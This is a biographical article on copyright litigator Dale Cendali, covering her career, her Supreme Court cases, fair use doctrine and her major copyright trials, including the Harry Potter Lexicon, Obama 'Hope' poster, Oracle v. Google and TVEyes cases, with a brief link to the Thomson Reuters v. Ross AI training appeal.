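# Dale Cendali: A Copyright Litigator's Career and Her Path to AI Cases

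## Education, career and standing in the profession

Dale Cendali is an American trial and appellate lawyer who heads the copyright, trademark, internet and advertising practice at Kirkland & Ellis from its New York office. Over about four decades, most of her cases have concerned books, films, brands and video games. She appears in AI news because of one client, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Thomson Reuters sued a start-up called Ross Intelligence for copying Westlaw material to train an AI search engine, and the legal news service Law360 names Cendali among Thomson Reuters' lawyers in the appeal. Ross lost that appeal on 29 September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, no US appeals court had ruled before on whether AI training can be fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission.

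### Education and early career

Cendali grew up in New York. *Truth, Justice and the Cendali Way* (Hennessy, 2007), a magazine profile based largely on her own recollections, describes a great-grandmother who interpreted for Italian immigrants in the city's courts and a mother who was interested in law when few women could make a career of it. At Yale, Cendali studied history and became president of the Yale Dramatic Association. According to *Dale Cendali, P.C*, Kirkland & Ellis' biography of her, she graduated from Yale in 1981 and from Harvard Law School in 1984, and was admitted to the New York bar in 1985. In her last year at Harvard she was editor-in-chief of the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, which in 1985 published her article on libel law proposing a national statute on corrections.

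Her first firm was Fried, Frank, Harris, Shriver & Jacobson in New York, according to Hennessy. She later moved to O'Melveny & Myers, where she made her reputation.

Cendali first gained national attention through press law. In 1995, while O.J. Simpson was on trial for murder, the Fox programme *A Current Affair* wanted to show the video of his wedding to Nicole Brown. Cendali, its outside counsel, advised that it could. Simpson sued in California for invasion of privacy and violation of his right of publicity, a person's control over the commercial use of his or her name and likeness. In court, Cendali produced Simpson's own recent book, which discussed the wedding and included pictures of it, and argued that he could not now block other people from a matter of public interest. She won. She told Hennessy that people at Fox had seen what she could do and started sending her more and bigger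 cases. One, in 2001, was a suit against Marvel Comics and others over the television series *Mutant X*, which Fox thought too close to its *X-Men* films. Cendali, who collects comics and owned about 35,000 by 2007, said she did not mind going up against Marvel.

At O'Melveny, Cendali also represented the Martha Graham Dance Center against Ron Protas, the choreographer's heir, who sued to stop it from using Graham's name or teaching her technique and dances. Cendali assumed for the sake of argument that Graham had left Protas everything she owned, and asked what Graham still owned when she died. By Cendali's account, her team proved that Graham had assigned the trademark rights to the Center during her lifetime, so Protas could not have inherited them.

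The other case connected her with J.K. Rowling. Nancy Stouffer, a self-published author, claimed that Rowling had taken names and terms from books Stouffer wrote in the 1980s. Cendali, who represented Warner Bros., asked for summary judgment (a ruling without trial when no material fact is in dispute). She also asked for sanctions because she wanted a public finding that the accusation was false. The judge granted both requests, found that Stouffer had submitted fraudulent documents and untruthful testimony, and fined her $50,000.

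Not all of her clients in those years were copyright owners bringing claims. Hennessy lists the social network MySpace, which Universal Music Group had sued over songs on the site, and the toy company MGA, which was then fighting Mattel over the Bratz dolls. By the time she left O'Melveny, she chaired its New York intellectual property and technology practice and its firmwide copyright, trademark and internet group.

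### The move to Kirkland & Ellis

Cendali joined Kirkland & Ellis on 9 March 2009 with two O'Melveny partners, Claudia Ray in New York and Diana Torres in Los Angeles. In Kirkland's announcement, she called the decision to leave O'Melveny very difficult and said she wanted to combine her copyright, trademark and internet practice with Kirkland's patent and technology practice. Kirkland was already strong in patent litigation and wanted to expand its other intellectual property work. John Desmarais, one of its New York partners, spoke of offering clients a "one-stop shop" for intellectual property disputes.

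She was franker about the move the next year. Crain's New York Business' *In Skittish Market, More Partners Jump Ship Sideways* (2010) reported that she had taken ten lawyers with her, and quoted her as saying she would not have gone without her core team. She had also considered how the firm's finances looked from outside, and might have hesitated to join a firm "desperate for my book of business." She brought at least one big case from O'Melveny, the Associated Press's dispute with the artist Shepard Fairey over the Obama "Hope" poster, according to The American Lawyer's *Starring Roles* (2010).

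The practice she now heads covers several areas of law that often arise in the same dispute. Copyright protects original expression, such as the text of a novel or the code of a program. Trademark law protects the names, logos and designs that buyers use to identify the source of a product. The group also handles false advertising and trade secrets, advises companies before they launch a product or brand, and recovers internet domain names. It represents either side in a dispute. In one recent trademark case, the drinks company Rise Brewing had obtained a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds a party until trial, to stop PepsiCo from selling "Mountain Dew Rise Energy" in the packaging at issue. PepsiCo then hired Kirkland, and the federal appeals court in New York overturned the injunction.

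The Legal 500's *Ms Dale Cendali*, an entry in a directory that ranks law firms, describes the firm as popular with video game companies and as a specialist in disputes where clear precedent does not yet exist. That specialty probably explains more about the AI work than any single earlier case does, because the group was already used to clients with copyright questions that no appeals court had answered.

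### Three cases at the Supreme Court

Kirkland writes in its biography of Cendali that she has "argued and won appeals before the U.S. Supreme Court." She has argued there twice and won once. A different lawyer argued another well-known case that is often listed with those two in accounts of her career, and the client lost.

That case was *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue*. Victor and Cathy Moseley ran a shop in Kentucky called "Victor's Little Secret", and in 1998 the lingerie company Victoria's Secret sued them for trademark dilution, which is the weakening of a famous mark by someone else's use of a similar one, even if no customer confuses the two businesses. The company won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed on 4 March 2003. Justice Stevens (2003) read the dilution statute of 1995 as requiring proof of actual dilution, which is much harder to show than a likelihood of it.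 Walter Dellinger, also of O'Melveny, argued for Victoria's Secret at the Supreme Court, whose docket does not list Cendali among the company's lawyers. Kirkland says she represented the company in the suit, which could mean that she worked on it in the lower courts or behind the scenes.

Cendali's contribution to the change in the law after the ruling is clearer. Trademark owners disliked the ruling, and in 2006 Congress passed the Trademark Dilution Revision Act, which requires only a likelihood of dilution. Kirkland describes Cendali as a key member of the International Trademark Association committee that helped rewrite the statute, and says she played a prominent part in preparing for the congressional hearings. World IP Review's *Dale Cendali* makes the slightly stronger claim that she helped draft the Act. Victoria's Secret then won under the new law, and in 2011 the Supreme Court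 declined to take the case again. The justices express no view on a case they decline to hear, so this left the lower court's judgment standing without affirming it, although Kirkland writes that the refusal affirmed the victory.

Cendali's own first argument came four weeks after the *Moseley* defeat, in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*. Fox had owned the copyright in *Crusade in Europe*, a 1949 television series that Time, Inc. made from General Eisenhower's war memoir. Fox never renewed the copyright, and the series entered the public domain in 1977. In 1995 Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut it to slightly more than half its length, gave it a new title and credits, and sold the result as its own for $25 a set. With no copyright left in the series, Fox turned to the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids a false designation of the "origin" of goods. Fox argued that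 Dastar had lied about where its videos came from. The trial court agreed and awarded twice Dastar's profits, and the appeals court upheld the award.

In *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp. et al* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected the theory without a dissent; Justice Breyer took no part. Justice Scalia reasoned that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical product, and Dastar had produced its own tapes. He argued that reading "origin" to cover the author of the content would create "a species of mutant copyright law" that never expired. He also thought it would be unworkable, because anyone who copied the film *Carmen Jones* after its copyright ran out might have to credit MGM, Oscar Hammerstein, Bizet, and Mérimée, who wrote the story behind the opera. Scalia added that Fox would have had an easy copyright claim if it had renewed its copyright.

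Fox also had a copyright claim. Doubleday, the publisher of Eisenhower's book, had renewed the book's copyright, and Fox held the television rights. After the ruling, Cendali told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, for *Reselling old TV series without credit does not violate trademark law* (2003), that a California court had already found Dastar liable for infringing the book. The appeals court upheld that outcome in 2005. Kirkland's statement that the case "ultimately ended" with a permanent injunction and a multimillion-dollar award for Fox refers to this copyright claim. Fox lost on the question Cendali argued in Washington, and the *Dastar* rule still limits what owners can do once a work is in the public domain. A related problem came up in the Ross case, because Westlaw's editors write their headnotes, short statements of single points of law, from judicial opinions that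 nobody owns.

She returned to the Court on 13 January 2020 for the jeans maker Lucky Brand. Marcel, a rival clothing company that owned the mark "Get Lucky", had settled a first lawsuit in 2003 and released certain claims. In a second lawsuit, Lucky Brand mentioned the release early on but did not pursue the point. When Marcel sued a third time, Lucky Brand raised the release again, and the appeals court held that it had missed its chance. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucky Brand Dungarees, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Marcel Fashions Group, Inc* (2019), Justice Sotomayor delivered a unanimous reversal in Lucky Brand's favour on 14 May 2020.

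Sotomayor answered that a defendant loses a defence in this way only if the old rules on repeat litigation would bar it, because either a court has already decided the same issue or the new suit brings the same claim. The third suit concerned different marks and later conduct, so Lucky Brand could use its defence. The client won completely, but the ruling settled only a point of procedure and did not address what a trademark or a copyright protects.

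### Teaching, bar work and honours

Cendali has taught at Harvard Law School alongside her practice since at least 2008, when *Lawyer Curses Potter Copyright Crimes* (Spitzer, 2008), a report for the student newspaper, called her a visiting professor. She teaches copyright and trademark litigation, and has been an adjunct, or part-time teacher, for most of the time since then. For the fall of 2026, Harvard Law School's *Dale Cendali* lists her as Covington & Burling Distinguished Visitor, a title named after another law firm, and Lecturer on Law.

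The International Trademark Association elected Cendali its Counsel, which Kirkland describes as the highest position open to an outside lawyer, and she has chaired its committees on dilution, enforcement and copyright. She chairs the American Bar Association intellectual property section's committee on amicus briefs, which are written arguments that outsiders submit to a court in someone else's case. She has also chaired the New York City Bar's committee on trademarks and unfair competition.

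In 2015 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, chose Cendali as an adviser to its restatement of copyright law. Of her professional posts, this one has the most bearing on copyright doctrine. Restatements set out the law of a subject in numbered rules with commentary, and judges cite them although they are not binding. A small group of academic reporters writes the drafts and advisers comment on them, so Cendali could influence the text but not control it. Copyright is an awkward subject for a restatement because Congress has already put most of the law into a statute, and how a restatement describes the courts' treatment of that statute can matter a good deal.

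Cendali's rankings are the hardest of her many honours to weigh. Chambers and Partners, a publisher of legal directories, draws on interviews with clients and other lawyers. Its profile, *About Dale Cendali*, reports that the publisher has repeatedly named her a "Star Individual" in New York and placed her in its top band nationwide for trademark and copyright. She has also been a contributing editor of its guide to those subjects. The IP Hall of Fame, which the trade magazine *IAM* runs, inducted her in 2023. Its entry, *Dale Cendali*, cites her work for Fox and Victoria's Secret in disputes that reached the Supreme Court but does not mention that both clients lost there.

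Awards for a particular event are easier to judge. *Managing Intellectual Property*, a trade magazine, named the Harry Potter Lexicon case its copyright trial of the year in 2009. In 2010, *The American Lawyer* named Cendali one of its "Laterals of the Year", a term for lawyers who change firms at the same rank, for her move to Kirkland. In 2024 it named her "Litigator of the Week" for a jury verdict about tattoos in a basketball video game.

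### Fair use in outline

Fair use is the central issue in many of Cendali's best-known copyright cases. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists examples of purposes that may qualify, including criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and requires courts to consider four factors.

Factor 1 is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Factor 2 is the nature of the copied work. A novel gets stronger protection than a telephone directory or a technical manual. Factor 3 is the amount taken, judged by importance as well as length, so a short passage can count heavily if it is the heart of the book. Factor 4 is the effect on the market for the work. The relevant harm is market substitution, which occurs when people buy the new product instead of the original or a licence for it. Sales lost because of a savage review do not count, because nobody reads the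 review instead of the book.

Courts weigh the fair use factors together, case by case. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so once the copyright owner has proved ownership and copying, the defendant must prove that the use was fair. This burden matters most under factor 4, where evidence about markets is often thin and gaps in it count against the defendant.

For about thirty years, the main argument over fair use has been about factor 1 and the idea of transformative use. The Supreme Court adopted the term in 1994 in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court asked whether the new work merely replaces the original or adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character. Lower courts came to apply this test broadly. Some treated a new meaning or message as nearly sufficient, and once judges had called a use transformative, they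 tended to find that the other factors favored fair use too.

*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) narrowed this. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use the portrait once as a reference for an illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of images from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to use another image from the series on a cover, and Goldsmith received nothing.

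The Supreme Court considered only the first fair use factor and ruled for Goldsmith by seven votes to two. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the majority, looked at the particular use in dispute rather than Warhol's art in general. The foundation had licensed a portrait of Prince to a magazine for a story about Prince, which was a commercial use and one for which photographers also license their portraits. She wrote that a new style or meaning could count but could not be enough by itself, because copyright also gives owners the right to control adaptations, and nearly every film of a novel adds new expression. Someone who copies for much the same purpose as the original needs some further justification. A parodist has one, since it is hard to mock a song without quoting it, but Warhol's image did not comment on Goldsmith's photograph. Justice Kagan, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, dissented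 sharply, arguing that the majority had stopped caring whether an artist had made something new and that this would harm later artists.

The *Warhol* decision made it harder to defend a product that serves the same purpose as its source. *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Sterne Kessler on the oral argument in the Ross appeal, drew much the same lesson from the judges' questions. But when Cendali tried the Harry Potter Lexicon case in 2008, fifteen years before *Warhol*, a publisher who had copied heavily from a novelist could still hope to make considerable headway by arguing that a reference book is a different kind of work from a story.

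## The Harry Potter Lexicon trial

Steven Vander Ark, a school librarian in Michigan, began taking notes on the Harry Potter novels in 1999 to keep track of the details. In 2000 he turned the notes into a free website, the Harry Potter Lexicon, which volunteers later helped him run. In *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. RDR Books*, Judge Robert Patterson (2008) recounted that an editor at Scholastic, Rowling's American publisher, thanked Vander Ark because staff had checked facts on the site while editing the sixth book. Rowling gave the site a fan award in 2004 and called it "my natural home."

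Vander Ark knew Rowling planned to write her own encyclopedia. He had told other fans that he would publish the Lexicon only online unless she gave permission, because she was "entitled to that market." In June 2007 he offered to work for her as an editor, and her agents replied that she would write the book alone. Then Roger Rapoport, who ran RDR Books, a small Michigan publisher, read about him in a local newspaper and suggested turning the site into a book. Rapoport told him that he had looked into the law and that the book would be legal. He also agreed to an unusual contract clause that made RDR, not the author, pay for any lawsuit.

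They planned an A-to-Z guide to the series' people, places, spells and creatures, using about half of the website's material. RDR wanted to print 10,000 copies by late October 2007, in time for Christmas and before anyone else could publish a guide to all seven novels.

Rowling's agent learned of the book from a trade advertisement. By then Cendali had represented Rowling in several disputes. Besides the Stouffer case, Kirkland lists a suit against the New York *Daily News* over the early release of excerpts from the fifth novel. Cendali later defended Scholastic against a claim that the fourth novel copied a 1987 children's book, *Willy the Wizard*, and the court dismissed the claim.

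The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote to RDR four times, starting on 18 September, and got no real answer. Rapoport went on selling foreign rights and told a German publisher that a lawsuit was unlikely. RDR sent Warner Bros. its own demand, claiming that the studio had used Vander Ark's timeline of the novels on its DVDs. When the studio asked for the manuscript, RDR told it to print out the website. On 31 October Cendali telephoned Rapoport to ask him one last time to stop or delay. He later testified that she had screamed at him for 20 minutes, according to courtroom notes published by a fan site (Anelli, 2008, *First Day of JKR/WB vs RDR Books Trial*). Rowling and Warner Bros. sued the same day as the call.

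Rowling had praised the website, so Cendali needed to explain why a book was different. She told a Harvard audience in November 2008 that Rowling "sees the Internet as this vast book club" but has other standards for print, Spitzer reported. The website was free, but the book would compete for shelf space with *Quidditch Through the Ages* and *Fantastic Beasts & Where to Find Them*, two short companion books that Rowling had written for charity and that had earned more than $30 million.

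### The trial

The trial opened in Manhattan on 14 April 2008 before Patterson, without a jury. Cendali, still at O'Melveny & Myers, was lead counsel for the plaintiffs. David Hammer was lead counsel for RDR and questioned the witnesses. Anthony Falzone, who ran the Fair Use Project at Stanford Law School, joined him pro bono and gave the opening and closing arguments. Kirkland describes the case as a trademark, false endorsement and copyright trial, but the plaintiffs had narrowed it to copyright before trial. RDR had already removed Rowling's praise from the back cover, after a survey for the plaintiffs found that 38% of respondents read it as an endorsement.

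Cendali argued in her opening that the Lexicon "takes too much and does too little", according to American Libraries' *Judge in Harry Potter Lawsuit Urges Settlement*. She contended that Vander Ark had copied more of Rowling's writing than a guide needs, which concerns the third fair use factor, and that he had added too little analysis for his use to be transformative, which concerns the first. Falzone replied that organising the details of seven long novels was itself transformative, and that Rowling was claiming the power to make a useful book disappear.

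Rowling was the first witness. Patterson had been willing to accept a written statement, but she wanted to appear. Cendali questioned her about the years of poverty in which she wrote the first novel, and then about the Lexicon manuscript, which Rowling called "lazy" and a "travesty", according to Publishers Weekly's *Rowling Takes the Stand in RDR Suit*. Rowling had made her own chart of the copied passages at her dining table. She said that if the court allowed the book, she might lose the will to write her own encyclopedia. When Hammer, trying to establish that an alphabetical list is useful, asked whether she had ever used a dictionary, she asked whether he meant that Vander Ark was going to teach her to spell.

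Vander Ark testified the next day that the book was a "ready reference" for readers who did not want to search some 200 chapters for a minor character. He explained the similar wording by saying that a guide to an invented world has no other source. He broke down when a lawyer asked whether he still felt part of the fan community. Publishers Weekly's *Day Two Brings Fresh Drama at Rowling Trial* also reported that Patterson ended the day by urging the parties to settle, complaining that the case seemed more "lawyer-driven" than "client-driven."

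Cendali questioned both literature experts on the last day. RDR's expert, Professor Janet Sorensen of Berkeley, said the Lexicon had helped her keep the characters straight. Under Cendali's cross-examination, she added that the novelist Samuel Richardson had written his own companion to *Pamela* because he disliked the existing ones. That answer helped RDR because it implied that Rowling could do the same. Cendali's expert, Jeri Johnson of Oxford, testified that other literary guides took far less from their sources, according to Publishers Weekly's *Rowling Trial Wraps Up on Day Three*. Patterson interrupted Johnson to say that conclusions without specifics did not help him. Under Hammer's questioning, she conceded that children might find the Lexicon useful.

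The Wall Street Journal's *Potter Trial* (2008), a post on its law blog, said that the defence did better that day and that Cendali's closing argument was short on specifics. The opinion partly supports this. Patterson compared the texts himself because he found that the plaintiffs' charts did not always quote the Lexicon accurately. He also declined to find infringement of Rowling's *Daily Prophet* newsletters or a set of wizard trading cards, because nobody had put the originals into evidence. But the novels and companion books were in evidence, and they were enough for him to find infringement.

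### The ruling

Patterson ruled on 8 September 2008. He had to decide whether RDR had infringed before he could consider fair use. RDR argued that Vander Ark mostly reported facts about the novels, and copyright does not protect facts. Patterson answered that these were "fictional facts", since a boggart changes shape only because Rowling decided that it does. The federal appeals court in New York had reasoned the same way about a trivia book on the sitcom *Seinfeld*. On that view, each of the Lexicon's 2,437 entries contained protected expression.

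The plaintiffs also argued that the Lexicon was a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, such as a film or an abridgement, that only the copyright owner may authorise. Patterson rejected this argument and wrote that they had misstated the decision in a case they relied on, which concerned a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*. That guide retold the episodes in order and in detail, whereas Vander Ark had reorganised the story's material so that readers could look things up, which gave the material a different purpose.

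For the same reason, Patterson found the use of the novels transformative under the first factor. Rowling wrote them to tell a story, while Vander Ark compiled a tool for finding things in them. Cendali objected that he had added no serious commentary, but Patterson thought this didn't matter because the book's value lay in its function as a reference. The book did not always serve that function, however. Vander Ark's five-page entry on Dumbledore had no citations to help readers find the passages, and he often seemed to repeat Rowling's phrases because he enjoyed them. The commercial purpose counted only slightly against RDR. Patterson saw no bad faith in RDR's evasive letters, since it had reasonably believed that the book was fair use.

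The third factor, the amount taken, weighed more heavily against RDR. Patterson objected to the copied language, though he accepted that a guide has to be fairly complete. The plaintiffs had suggested that a few phrases would be enough for the Dumbledore entry, and he replied that entries so short would not serve readers.

The entry on Clankers shows what Patterson considered too much copying. In the last novel, Clankers are metal noisemakers that people shake to keep back the dragon guarding the deepest vaults of the wizards' bank. Rowling likens the sound to "miniature hammers on anvils." Vander Ark wrote "tiny hammers on anvil", without quotation marks, and kept most of the surrounding sentence. He also presented Harry's guess about how the dragon had learned to fear the noise as fact. Patterson did not object to an entry that named Clankers and explained what they did. An entry reading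 "metal noisemakers that keep the dragon away from visitors to the vaults", followed by the chapter number, would have told readers what they needed without copying the simile. Vander Ark showed he could write this way elsewhere, when he reduced seven pages of a lesson on boggarts to one plain phrase.

Patterson found with little discussion that the second factor favoured Rowling, because fiction gets strong protection. Under the fourth factor, he considered her books separately. He did not believe a Scholastic executive's testimony that a child who read the Lexicon would lose interest in the novels. He also did not count competition with Rowling's planned encyclopedia as harm, because reference guides are not derivative works and she had no exclusive right to that market. But he found that copying the songs and poems from the novels could harm a market for licensing them, although neither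 side had offered testimony on this.

The companion books differed from the novels because they were already reference works of a sort. *Fantastic Beasts* is an alphabetical guide to creatures, and *Quidditch Through the Ages* describes the teams and rules of the wizards' sport. Both have fewer than 60 pages, and Vander Ark had copied most of their content. Asked what he had left out about one team, the Chudley Cannons, he admitted that "it looks like we pretty much caught it all." His use of these books was therefore only slightly transformative, and the Lexicon was a market substitute for them because a reader who owned it would have little reason to buy them. RDR would have had a much better chance if the case had been about the novels alone, since its purpose was mostly transformative and the harm to their sales was close to zero.

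### The remedy and the revised book

Patterson permanently barred RDR from publishing the manuscript. He also awarded statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving a loss. The range was $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and he chose the minimum because the Lexicon had never gone on sale. The total was $6,750 for seven novels and two companion books.

The judge's reasons for the injunction do not fit easily with his reasoning on the fourth fair use factor. He had held that RDR was free to compete with Rowling's encyclopedia, yet he counted her testimony that the Lexicon would destroy her will to write it as evidence of irreparable harm. He also relied on the likely loss of companion book sales, which was a stronger reason.

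Patterson also measured the copying against the seven novels together, as the appeals court had done with *Seinfeld* episodes, instead of one at a time. *Nimmer on Copyright*, the leading treatise, had criticised that method before the Lexicon ruling, warning that the longer a series grows, the more its owner can control and the less other people can write about it. Patterson defended the method in a footnote, saying the danger was smaller here because the novels tell one continuous story, whereas a series of separate tales might call for a different approach. This is a reasonable answer on infringement. It is less clear why he then counted the novels as seven separate works when he calculated damages, though at the minimum rate the difference was only $4,500.

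Both sides could claim a partial victory. Rowling had stopped the book as written, and Cendali told the Harvard audience that it would have been "a regurgitation in alphabetical order." On the day of the ruling, Falzone (2008), in *Avada Kedavra*, called the result wrong but welcomed the court's view that authors have no general right to stop guides to their work. He was the losing lawyer, but he described the holding accurately. The trade newsletter Publishers Lunch also called the ruling mixed, in the headline of Cader (2008), *Rowling Wins over RDR, but Judge's Ruling Is Mixed*. As a precedent, the decision probably helped future writers of guides more than novelists, because it clarified what those writers could safely do. However, its weight was limited because a trial court's opinion does not bind other judges.

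RDR filed an appeal and then withdrew it, according to the docket at Justia, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Vander Ark instead rewrote the manuscript to address some of Rowling's and the judge's objections. The revised Lexicon came out in January 2009, Falzone writes in *Rowling v. RDR Books*. On the last day of the trial, Rowling had told the court that she had never wanted to stop Vander Ark from writing a guide. She said "Do your book," but asked that he change it to take less.

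## Other copyright cases before AI training

By February 2009 Anthony Falzone, one of RDR's lawyers in the Lexicon trial, was again representing the opposing side in a fair use case involving one of Cendali's clients, this time the Associated Press (AP).

### The Obama "Hope" poster

Early in 2008 the street artist Shepard Fairey made a red, white and blue portrait of Barack Obama with the word "Hope" beneath it. He based it, without a licence, on an Associated Press (AP) photograph that Mannie Garcia had taken in April 2006. When the AP asked for credit and payment, Fairey sued in federal court in Manhattan to have the poster declared fair use, and the AP counterclaimed for infringement.

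Fairey told the court that he had based the poster on a picture of Obama with the actor George Clooney. He had actually used a close-up of Obama alone, gazing upward, which was much closer to the finished poster. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Artist Shepard Fairey Pleads Guilty in Manhattan Federal Court to Contempt Charge* (2012) that he created fake documents to support the Clooney story, tried to delete files that contradicted it, and coached a witness. Kirkland & Ellis says the AP's demands for evidence forced him to confess, which he did in 2009, and Falzone's team withdrew from the case. Fairey later pleaded guilty to criminal contempt and received two years' probation, a $25,000 fine and 300 hours of community service (Los Angeles Times, *Shepard Fairey gets two years' probation in Obama 'Hope' poster case*, 2012).

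The AP had already settled with Fairey in January 2011, with neither side giving up its view of the law. Fairey agreed not to use AP photographs without a licence, and the two sides agreed to share the rights to "Hope" merchandise and work together on new images, according to Adweek's *Judge Dismisses Shepard Fairey/AP Copyright Claims, Settlement Includes Collaborative Project*.

The AP still had a claim against Obey Clothing, which had put the portrait on T-shirts and sweatshirts under a licence from Fairey's company. Obey argued that photographs get only thin protection and that Fairey had changed this one enough. In *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of the Associated Press's Motion*, Cendali, Ray and colleagues cited Fairey's testimony that he had considered about 200 pictures and picked this one because it was a "strong portrait", with the light falling well on Obama's face. They argued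 that those qualities came from Garcia's choices of angle, lens and moment. The AP claimed only this photographic expression of Obama's face and pose, not the face or pose themselves. Their main precedent was a 1992 ruling against the sculptor Jeff Koons, who had copied a photograph of a couple with puppies.

Obey also wanted to rely on whatever fair use defence Fairey would have had as an artist. Cendali's team replied that courts judge each defendant by its own conduct, and compared Obey to a copy shop. A student may have a good excuse for copying a chapter to study, but a shop that sells copies to the whole class can't rely on that excuse. Obey had sold to more than 100 retailers and, as Cendali's team pointed out, had given nothing to Obama's campaign.

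Judge Alvin Hellerstein accepted only part of this. "This was exploitation of an image," he told Obey's lawyers, according to Law360's *AP's Copyright Suit Over Obama Image Heads to Trial* (2011). His order in *Fairey et al v. The Associated Press* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2011) removed Obey's fair use defence. But Cendali had also asked him to rule that the image infringed, and he left that for a jury. Kirkland & Ellis's statement that it won summary judgment for the AP in the Fairey case is therefore too broad, although the same entry later correctly limits the win to the fair use defence.

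Obey settled the case days before trial and promised to license any AP photograph it used in future, according to Poynter's *AP and Obey Clothing settle copyright infringement lawsuit* (2011). So no court decided whether the poster infringed or whether Fairey had a fair use defence.

### Oracle v. Google

Java is a programming language with a large library of ready-made routines, which programmers call by short standard names. The "declaring code" sets out those names and organises the routines, and the "implementing code" carries out their tasks. When Google built its Android phone system, it wrote its own implementing code but copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so that Java programmers could write Android apps without learning a new set of names. Oracle bought Java's creator, Sun Microsystems, in 2010 and sued Google the same year.

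In 2012 the trial judge, William Alsup, held that copyright did not cover the declaring code or its organisation. He saw them as a method of operating the program, and the Copyright Act excludes methods of operation. Cendali had been objecting to this sort of reasoning for years. In a 1995 article for *The National Law Journal*, she criticised an appeals court for refusing to protect the menu commands of the Lotus spreadsheet on the same ground.

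Cendali led Kirkland's team on Oracle's appeal, alongside the law firm Orrick, whose partner Joshua Rosenkranz argued it. On 9 May 2014 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, reversed Alsup's ruling. It reasoned that Sun's engineers could have named and arranged the routines in many ways. For example, they could have called "Math.max" "Arith.larger" instead. The court held that functional code can still contain creative choices that copyright protects, and that Google's wish to let programmers use familiar names was a matter for fair use. The Supreme Court turned down Google's petition in 2015.

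Oracle eventually lost on fair use. A jury found for Google in 2016, the Federal Circuit overturned the verdict in 2018, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for Google on 5 April 2021. Justice Breyer's majority opinion assumed for the sake of argument that the declaring code was copyrightable, so the 2014 holding stood but did not help Oracle. Breyer found that all four fair use factors favoured Google. He reasoned that declaring code was further from the core of copyright than most programs because much of its value came from the time programmers had spent learning it. Google had taken only 0.4% of the Java interface and had used it to build something new for smartphones. Breyer also thought that Sun had been badly placed to succeed in that market, and that enforcing the copyright would let Oracle restrict the development of future programs.

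Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, thought the majority had skipped the question of copyrightability because the answer would have undone its fair use analysis. He also saw clear market harm. After Android appeared, Amazon used Android's free availability to negotiate a 97.5% discount on its Java licence, which is a strong point under factor 4. Lawyers in the Ross case were still arguing over how far Breyer's reasoning extends beyond software.

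Kirkland & Ellis ends its account of the case with the 2014 victory and the defeat of Google's first petition, but its team probably stayed longer. The Legal 500 writes that Cendali represented Oracle "in the Supreme Court and throughout", and Kirkland & Ellis' *Representative Matters by Industry*, a list of cases handled by her partner Joshua Simmons, includes the Supreme Court among the courts that heard the case. However, the list could be referring only to the 2015 petition, and "throughout" is too strong because other firms tried the case in 2012. Orrick led at the Supreme Court, where Rosenkranz again argued, so Cendali played at most a supporting part in the final defeat.

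### Fox News v. TVEyes

TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and turned the closed captions into a searchable transcript. For about $500 a month, a company could search for its product's name and watch up to ten minutes of every broadcast that had mentioned it. Fox News sued over 19 of its programmes. Fox said TVEyes had earlier asked for a licence and failed to get one.

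Hellerstein also presided over this case. He held that searching by keyword, watching the results and storing them were fair use, but that downloading clips, emailing them freely and searching for them by date and time were not. Both sides appealed, and Cendali argued for Fox.

Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, so it accepted, for the purposes of the case, that TVEyes could copy all its captions into a searchable database. That narrowed the dispute to whether customers could then watch the programmes. It also made it easier to distinguish Google Books, in which the same appeals court had allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine.

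In *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018), Judge Jacobs of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit compared TVEyes with Google Books. Google showed searchers three-line snippets, no more than three per book for any search term, and blocked about a fifth of each book's text. TVEyes showed ten-minute clips, and because news items are short, a clip usually included everything Fox said on the subject. The third fair use factor, the amount of the work used, therefore clearly favoured Fox.

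Factor 4 also favoured Fox. TVEyes' customers paid well to search and watch television clips, which Jacobs took as proof of a market worth millions of dollars. TVEyes therefore deprived Fox of licence fees, and the failed talks did not entitle it to use the programmes without paying. TVEyes argued that research was a new purpose, but Jacobs answered that customers watched the clips to learn the news, as any Fox viewer does.

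He nevertheless called the watch function "somewhat transformative" because it delivered the right clip so efficiently, and he found that factor 1 slightly favored TVEyes. Judge Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted this reasoning, because the search function found the clip and the watch function only delivered it unchanged. Kaplan's argument was stronger, and *Warhol* has since strengthened it further. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2018, according to Copyright Alliance's *Fox News Network v. TVEyes*, and TVEyes could keep its search engine but not its Fox clips.

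### Audible Captions

In 2019 Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, announced a feature that would display the words of a book on the screen as the narrator read them. Audible had no text files for this and used software to transcribe the recordings. Cendali represented the seven publishers, including the five largest in the United States, that sued Audible in Manhattan before the feature became available for their books.

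The publishers argued that they had licensed Audible to sell audio, and that the right to distribute the text was separate, which they used to sell print books and e-books. Audible answered that listeners saw only a few words at a time and could not turn pages, so nobody would use the captions in place of a book. It claimed fair use and argued that any dispute over what its licences allowed was a matter of contract law.

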